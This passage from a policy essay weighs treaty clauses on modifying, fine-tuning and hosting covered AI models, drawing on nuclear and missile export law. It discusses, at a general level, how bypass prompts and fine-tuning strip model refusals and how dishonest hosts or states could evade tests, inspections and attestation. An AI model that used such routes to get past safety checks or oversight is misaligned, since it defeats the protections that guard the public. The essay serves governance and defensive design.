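| A prompt defeats the safeguards of an unmodified model | No | Disputable | No |

All three clauses deal badly with theft. If hackers steal a company's weights, the company has not transferred them, so its government has not broken its promise. The hackers may also work for a government that never joined the treaty. Section 123 addresses theft with a separate promise of adequate physical security, and an AI treaty would need a similar promise for the computers that store weights. A member state that had stolen a model would be unlikely to ask permission before removing the model's refusals, as the consent clause would require.

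The consent clause is not enough on its own because it would allow open release. A developer could publish a covered model, and the clause would then forbid everyone who downloaded it from modifying it, which they could do at home in minutes. Governments could prosecute a few of the people who modified it anyway, but they could not recall the modified models. The possession and control clauses would both forbid the release itself.

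The control clause also has a weakness when fine-tuning is hosted, because a filter for biological weapons counts as a decision by the host even if it misses four in ten dangerous answers. Drafters could require filters to catch a minimum share of dangerous answers, but they would then need an agreed way to measure that share. The consent clause avoids this problem because the loss of refusals triggers it, however good the filters are.

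If a prompt gets past a filter built to detect the right danger, the host has made a decision, though a mistaken one, and keeps control under the definition. If the model's refusals were the only protection, every user who learned the prompt would gain control, and the host's government could be in breach of the clause before the host knew the prompt existed.

### What a modification rule would miss

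The consent clause would not have applied to the case that led the US government to restrict Anthropic's models in June 2026, because Amazon's researchers had only prompted Fable. This is a serious gap, and redefining "modification" would not close it. A clause broad enough to cover prompts would treat anyone who used a cleverly worded prompt as having altered the model.

Bypass prompts and fine-tuning call for different remedies, however. When someone finds a prompt that works, the host can add a classifier that protects against it for every customer, as Anthropic did. A treaty could require hosts to report serious bypasses and fix them within a set time. But a model that has lost its refusals through fine-tuning stays that way, and it will answer questions its owner hasn't thought of yet. The objection therefore shows that a modification clause would not be sufficient, but gives no reason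 to leave one out.

The objection that a modification rule cannot replace a possession rule is also correct. The largest gap in a modification rule is that anyone who holds the weights can modify them without a host, so governments that gave up the possession rule would be relying on promises like those GAO found so difficult to check. A modification rule in turn covers the largest gap in a possession rule, which permits a host to remove refusals for any customer in the world.

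### How much harmless tuning would it catch?

Many people modify models, nearly all for harmless purposes. Williams and colleagues note that Hugging Face alone reportedly hosted over 900,000 models by early 2025, many of them apparently modified versions of others. They also found surprisingly few verifiable cases of harm from modified models, partly because it is hard to prove that the modification was responsible. Requiring all these people to ask permission would clearly burden them, while the benefit is so far mostly hypothetical.

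Limiting the rule to covered models would remove most of this burden. Nuclear law similarly requires approval for every change to plutonium but only for certain changes to ordinary reactor fuel. Regulators in other industries also separate small changes from large ones. Drug makers in the EU and Britain can make minor changes to an approved medicine by notifying the regulator, but need approval for major ones. Modifying a certified aircraft in the United States or the EU requires a supplemental certificate, which covers the effect on the whole aircraft as well as the new part.

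Even for covered models, hosts could not wait for a government to examine each job. Missile assurances can take over a month, while a fine-tuning job can finish in minutes. Governments could instead approve all jobs of a certain kind in advance, an approach the United States has tried with nuclear fuel.

In the 1980s the United States negotiated an agreement that would let Japan reprocess American-supplied fuel for 30 years without asking each time, including at plants not yet built. GAO's *B-230201* (1988), a legal opinion for the House Foreign Affairs Committee, concluded that the agreement did not satisfy the Atomic Energy Act. The Act requires officials to give the most weight to "timely warning", meaning that the United States would learn of a diversion well before the other country could turn the material into a bomb. GAO did not believe anyone could be confident of this for 30 years,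 because Japan's technical abilities and its relations with Washington might change. After giving blanket consent, the United States could only watch what happened and, in an extreme case, end the agreement.

GAO pointed to a middle course in which the two governments could write the conditions for approval into the agreement, and American officials could then quickly approve individual requests that met them. The buyer would have predictable terms, and the United States would still make a separate decision on each request.

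Hosted fine-tuning suits that arrangement well because a computer can check the conditions. The parties would agree on tests, the host would run them on every tuned version, and any version that passed could go into use at once. An official would need to decide only on the versions that failed. Some of those would deserve approval, such as a model that a vetted laboratory needs for vaccine research.

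Under the timely-warning standard, the tests also have to come before use, because a customer can get a dangerous answer within seconds of a model becoming available.

### Testing the model instead of judging intent

Williams and colleagues sketch a rule for domestic law under which someone who modifies a regulated model would have duties if they had "intentionally or knowingly" altered its safeguards in a significant way. The rule would also cover people with other reasons to think they had created an unacceptable risk, such as a warning from the developer or a new version that was much better at dangerous tasks. They would have to register the modification and show either that it was safe or that they had added protections.

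This is fair to an honest company that weakens a model by accident, but it works less well in a treaty. An inspector cannot easily find out what a foreign laboratory intended. The laboratory could say it only wanted a more helpful assistant, and this would be plausible because ordinary instruction data has weakened the refusals of many models in experiments. The danger is also the same whether the laboratory removed the refusals by accident or on purpose.

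Looking at the training data instead does not solve the problem because, as Williams and colleagues point out, it may be impossible to separate data about biological weapons from data about biology. They consider a modified model's measured abilities a better guide to some risks, but nobody can measure these until the modification is complete. That may be too late if the person modifying the model has the weights, whereas a host can finish the training, test the result and delete it before the customer uses it.

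The consent clause could then apply to use:

A clause on modification might read, "No party shall allow a host to deploy a modified version of a covered model until that version has passed the agreed tests or the authority named in this treaty has consented."

Under this version, intent matters only for punishment. The host has the test results, so it knows the safeguards are weaker even if the customer does not.

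Suppose the test uses 500 dangerous requests that customers have never seen, and a version fails if it answers at least 10 percentage points more of them than the original does. If the original answers 10 requests (2%) and the tuned version answers 75 (15%), the host must block the tuned version. For a model that answers about 5% of such requests, the standard error is about one percentage point (√(0.05 × 0.95 / 500) ≈ 0.01), so chance alone would rarely produce a failure. Differences between random seeds also matter less than in research, because the host tests the version it is about to run and doesn't have to predict the result from the data.

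The margin is hard to choose. A margin of ten points may be too generous for a model that could help someone make a pathogen, since a customer can ask the same question several times, but a smaller one would block more honest customers. The automatic judges that score answers also make mistakes, so a person would need to review disputed failures.

A second test would have to look for new dangerous abilities, because a customer can add knowledge as well as remove refusals. Some harmful models would still pass the tests, so a host would need to keep filters and monitoring on during use, even for models that had passed.

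### Who would give consent?

A consent rule gives power to whoever can withhold consent. Williams and colleagues warn that rules on suppliers could entrench the suppliers' power over those who modify their models, and could lead suppliers to keep customers' conversations for long periods as proof of monitoring. The stakes are higher between states, because a country without a frontier model would depend on a few foreign companies and their governments to adapt a model to its language or hospitals.

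South Korea's experience with nuclear fuel suggests how this could look to the customer. According to Kim (2026), in *The U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Is a Test Case for South Korean Uranium*, South Korea sought advance American consent to enrich and reprocess but could not get it, although that has begun to change. In July 2026 the United States signed an agreement with Saudi Arabia that opened the possibility of enrichment on Saudi soil, subject to a two-year study. *US must end double standard on Korea's nuclear fuel rights* (The Korea Times, 2026) objected to the difference in treatment. A day after the signing, President Donald Trump announced that the deal would go ahead only if Saudi Arabia normalised relations with Israel, a condition unrelated to the safety of a fuel plant. The United States and South Korea were still discussing changes to their own agreement in September, according to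 *US ambassador, Seoul's vice FM discuss implementation of summit agreements* (The Korea Times, 2026).

An AI treaty could reduce this problem by giving the power of consent to a joint body, publishing the criteria and treating a tuned model that passes the tests as approved. No government could then attach unrelated conditions to a hospital's fine-tuning job. The customer would need the body's consent only if the model failed the tests.

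That would not make a host accept the customer. The MTCR explicitly gives members no right to one another's technology and no duty to supply it, and governments with leading AI companies would probably insist on the same principle. OpenAI is already closing its fine-tuning service for commercial reasons. So the objection still has some force, but most of the dependence it describes comes from the shortage of frontier models and would exist without a treaty. Models too weak to be covered could still be modified freely.

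Companies might also try to avoid the rule by moving the work. Williams and colleagues describe a developer that sets up a subsidiary to do training forbidden to the parent, and suggest holding responsible whoever has economic authority over the work. In a treaty, the possession clause would also help, because the parent could not send a covered model's weights to a subsidiary in a country the parties had not approved.

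### Checking a commercial host

Inspectors would first need a record of each fine-tuning job. EU food law offers a simple model, since it requires every business to be able to identify a product's supplier and buyer. A host could record the customer, the base model, the training settings, the test results and the identifier of the finished version. Inspectors could then compare these records with the versions on the servers, much as the United States compares nuclear inventories with five of its partners. The treaty should require reports of these records at fixed intervals, since the American agencies that could request reports at any time seldom did.

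Training files are more sensitive, and requiring every host to store them would expose medical records and trade secrets. A host could instead keep a cryptographic fingerprint of each file, a short code computed from its contents. The code does not disclose the data, but an inspector can use it to check whether a file the customer later hands over is the one the host used. A customer who refuses to hand over the file would at least attract attention.

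Records would also help governments deal with customers who switch hosts. Governments could copy the missile regime's practice of consulting whoever refused a buyer before supplying something similar. Without such consultation, a laboratory whose tuned model was rejected by one company could upload the same file to another host the next day.

Relying on the host's own test results means trusting the host. Ansari found that AI providers' evaluation reports are neither independent nor protected against tampering. Inspectors would therefore need to retest some of the tuned versions with questions the host had not seen.

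Inspectors can catch a negligent host by retesting a small random sample of its tuned versions, but they would need a much larger sample to find a rare malicious customer. If a host has 10,000 tuned versions and through carelessness 500 of them lack refusals, a random sample of 100 has about a 99% chance of including at least one of the 500 (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰). If only ten versions lack refusals, a sample of 300 has about a 26% chance of including any of them, and inspectors would have to test about 2,600 to reach 95%. Because the tests are automatic, inspectors might do better to retest every version of the most dangerous models.

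Retesting requires access to the host's machines. American nuclear agreements lack specific rights of access, and the missile regime provides for inspection only where possible. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would go much further, giving inspectors continuing physical access to large groups of AI chips, at first to determine whether the chips were training models or only running them. The same inspectors could also retest tuned models.

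### Proving which model is running

A dishonest host could show inspectors a well-behaved version of the model and run a different one for its customer. Preventing this requires proof of which version produced a given answer.

One method uses a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a chip designed so that even the machine's owner cannot alter it. When the model loads, the chip computes a fingerprint of the weights and signs it with a secret key. An inspector compares the signed fingerprint with that of the version that passed the tests. For a LoRA-tuned model, the fingerprint would have to cover both the original weights and the adapter, because changing either one changes the model.

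Ansari reports that the technology for remote proof exists, for example in Nvidia's H100 and B200 chips, but that none of the four large providers in the study offers such proof through its model service. The paper estimates that offering it could take two to three years. Scher and colleagues also consider remote proof immature, and add that owners could evade it if inspectors did not know where the chips were.

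Another method, the zero-knowledge proof, would show mathematically, without revealing the weights, that a particular model had produced an answer. Researchers have demonstrated it on small models. For frontier models, Ansari finds that it still requires orders of magnitude too much extra computing, and estimates that practical use is five to ten years away. Anthropic and Google already sign parts of their models' reasoning so that their own systems can recognise it, but outsiders cannot use those signatures to verify the source.

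All of these methods establish which model the host is running, but not whether it is safe. Even a model without refusals could have a perfect signature, so proof of identity is useful only together with the tests.

### When a state runs the service

These checks depend on the company obeying its government, or at least fearing it. Ansari rated seventeen of the twenty governance measures inadequate, and none adequate, against a highly capable state that runs models on its own infrastructure. The inadequate measures include output filters, usage records, customer checks and emergency shutdown, which all depend on the honesty of the platform's operator, in this case the adversary.

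Three measures received a partial rating. Proof from a sealed chip and cryptographic signatures are difficult to forge, but a state might steal or compromise the keys. Limits on requests retain some value if the state still needs a commercial platform to reach a large market, but a secret programme for one laboratory would not need one.

The ratings are one researcher's deliberately cautious judgements of each measure on its own, whereas a treaty could combine several measures with on-site inspectors. Ansari expects international agreements, export controls and hardware controls to fill some of the gap. But even the strict draft by Scher and colleagues would leave groups of chips equivalent to up to 16 H100s outside its monitored facilities. That is ample for a small fine-tuning job, so a government that already had the weights could remove the model's refusals on computers not subject to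 inspection.

A state could also run a model for an ally. Its own officials would accept the ally's training file, apply the tests and write the records, so the other parties would see only what the state chose to report. This would breach the control and consent clauses but not the possession clause, because the weights would stay where they were. The other parties would probably learn of the breach only through intelligence or a whistleblower.
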